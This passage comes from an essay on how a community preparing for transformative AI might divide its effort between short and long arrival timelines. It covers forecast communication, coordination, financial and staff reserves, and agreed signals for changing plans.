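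Asayama and colleagues also expect a climate deadline to backfire. If the predicted disaster doesn't happen on time, people may decide that scientists raised a false alarm. Politicians who face a deadline may try to extend it, for example by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth while emissions continue. The alarm mostly reaches people who are already worried, and it alienates others whose support any lasting policy needs. These are warnings, and the paper doesn't measure whether trust in climate science fell, so the size of any damage is unknown.

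In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other forecasters. So a movement that admits doubt about its timelines may lose attention to people who give firm dates. However, Rode and Fischbeck argue that scientists who try to appear unanimous may make a catastrophe seem more serious but undermine their own credibility.

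Predicting a date and missing it damages a movement only if AI comes late, when the movement still has years of persuading to do. In the invented example without growth, at the best split, a unit is worth the same whether AI comes soon or late, after allowing for probability. Suppose naming a firm date persuades outsiders to supply two more units if AI comes soon, but discredits the movement enough to lose six of their 60 units if AI comes late. Naming the date then does about three times as much harm as good.

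Recruiters can create urgency without taking that risk. For a general audience, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Another forum user would give the dates by which AI has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving, as American universities do when they report the range of their students' test scores.

### Specialists in a diversified community

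A community can prepare for several dates without each member doing so. At the best split, an extra unit of work is worth the same whether it goes to short or long timelines, so people should work wherever they can get the most done. Delaney expects staff at the leading AI companies and people in key government posts to concentrate on very short timelines, and secondary-school pupils on longer ones, even if they all share a forecast.

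People can divide themselves badly between the two cases if they ignore one another's choices. Suppose the 30 units are 30 people, and each counts only the work outsiders will supply, which is 10 units in the early case and 60 in the late one. Without growth, one person's work appears to be worth 0.03 in the early case and about 0.012 in the late one, so all 30 choose the early case. Ten of them would together have done about 25% more good by choosing the late case. If growth triples each person's late work, the values become 0.03 and 0.035, and all 30 choose the late case.

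They can fix this without a leader. If they choose one after another and each can see the earlier choices, then without growth they stop joining the early case once 20 people have joined. But they need up-to-date information about who is working on what, including funded projects that haven't started. Large funders have much of this information and could publish it without revealing the details of individual grants.

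Differences of opinion also spread people across short and long timelines, because people prepare for the timeline they expect. But this makes the community's portfolio depend on who happens to have joined and which views are fashionable. It can also leave unintended gaps. Wiblin told Ord that he knew of no organisation dedicated to working out what society should do when there is no work left for people. Building one would take perhaps three years, which may be why people who worry about short timelines haven't tried.

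Ord suggested listing what people would wish somebody had started if they learned they had ten or fifteen more years. A reader of Delaney proposed a fuller version, a grid with a row for each kind of work and a column for each range of dates. Even rough ratings of high, medium or low leverage would show which projects are useful no matter when AI arrives. Adding how much effort each project receives would also show where the community has left gaps.

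### Choices that survive a wrong forecast

Recruiting experienced people would probably be useful on every timeline. An engineer who needs three months of preparation can contribute before 2029, and can train others if AI takes longer. Programmes that produce direct work while they train people have the same advantage. A policy fellowship whose members draft laws for a legislator produces useful work even if AI arrives before any of them reaches a senior post. These programmes are safe choices only while there are suitable people to recruit and supervise, so they can't use the entire budget.

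A movement needs reserves in case AI comes late, because one that spends all its money and exhausts its staff by 2028 will be weak if AI comes in 2035. Ord thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to be resolved until events are upon us, so a movement shouldn't count on learning the date before it has to spend its reserves. Cook and Dickens's models give different answers about how much to hold back, but how the money is invested also matters. MacAskill and Taylor point out in a note for Forethought that shares in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if AI comes soon, and that their price could collapse in a slump if it doesn't. Money meant for the 2030s should therefore not be invested mainly in those shares.

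A reserve can also consist of people and plans. Staff with general skills can move between projects, and a tested curriculum can still be used if funding arrives a few years later. An organisation that keeps one person in touch with a dormant network of teachers or officials can revive it much faster than it could build a new one.

The split will need to change as forecasts do, but the mood among experts is a poor guide to when to change it. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he described them as alien tools that were rocking his profession. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that he recorded a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, but opinion swung back before he could publish it. An organisation that followed each swing would have closed its slow programmes, reopened them and closed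 them again.

In the example without growth, a community that keeps its 20–10 split when the chance of early arrival rises from 30% to 40% loses about 4% of the best possible benefit. If the chance rises to 50%, it loses about 10%. Breaking off a course or dismissing staff could easily reduce the benefit by more than 4%, so it makes sense to ignore small changes in the chance and agree in advance which large ones will lead to a new split.

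The signs should be events that outsiders can check. For example, independent assessors might find that AI has doubled the pace of research at several companies, and find the same six months later. The community would then stop opening programmes that take more than three years to produce results, but let existing students finish. A binding international limit on AI development would be a sign of longer timelines, and would free money for school outreach and doctoral training.

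Ord's comments on forecasting suggest two precautions. First, reaching an agreed threshold on a test should trigger a change of budget, not an announcement that transformative AI has arrived, because nobody knows what score corresponds to it. Second, a community should follow government decisions as well as technical signs. Ord complains that some forecasters predict when companies could build a system, not when they will. If governments decide to wait, people have more time for slow work even though the technology would have been ready. A community that followed only the technical signs would close its slow programmes just when they had become worth expanding.
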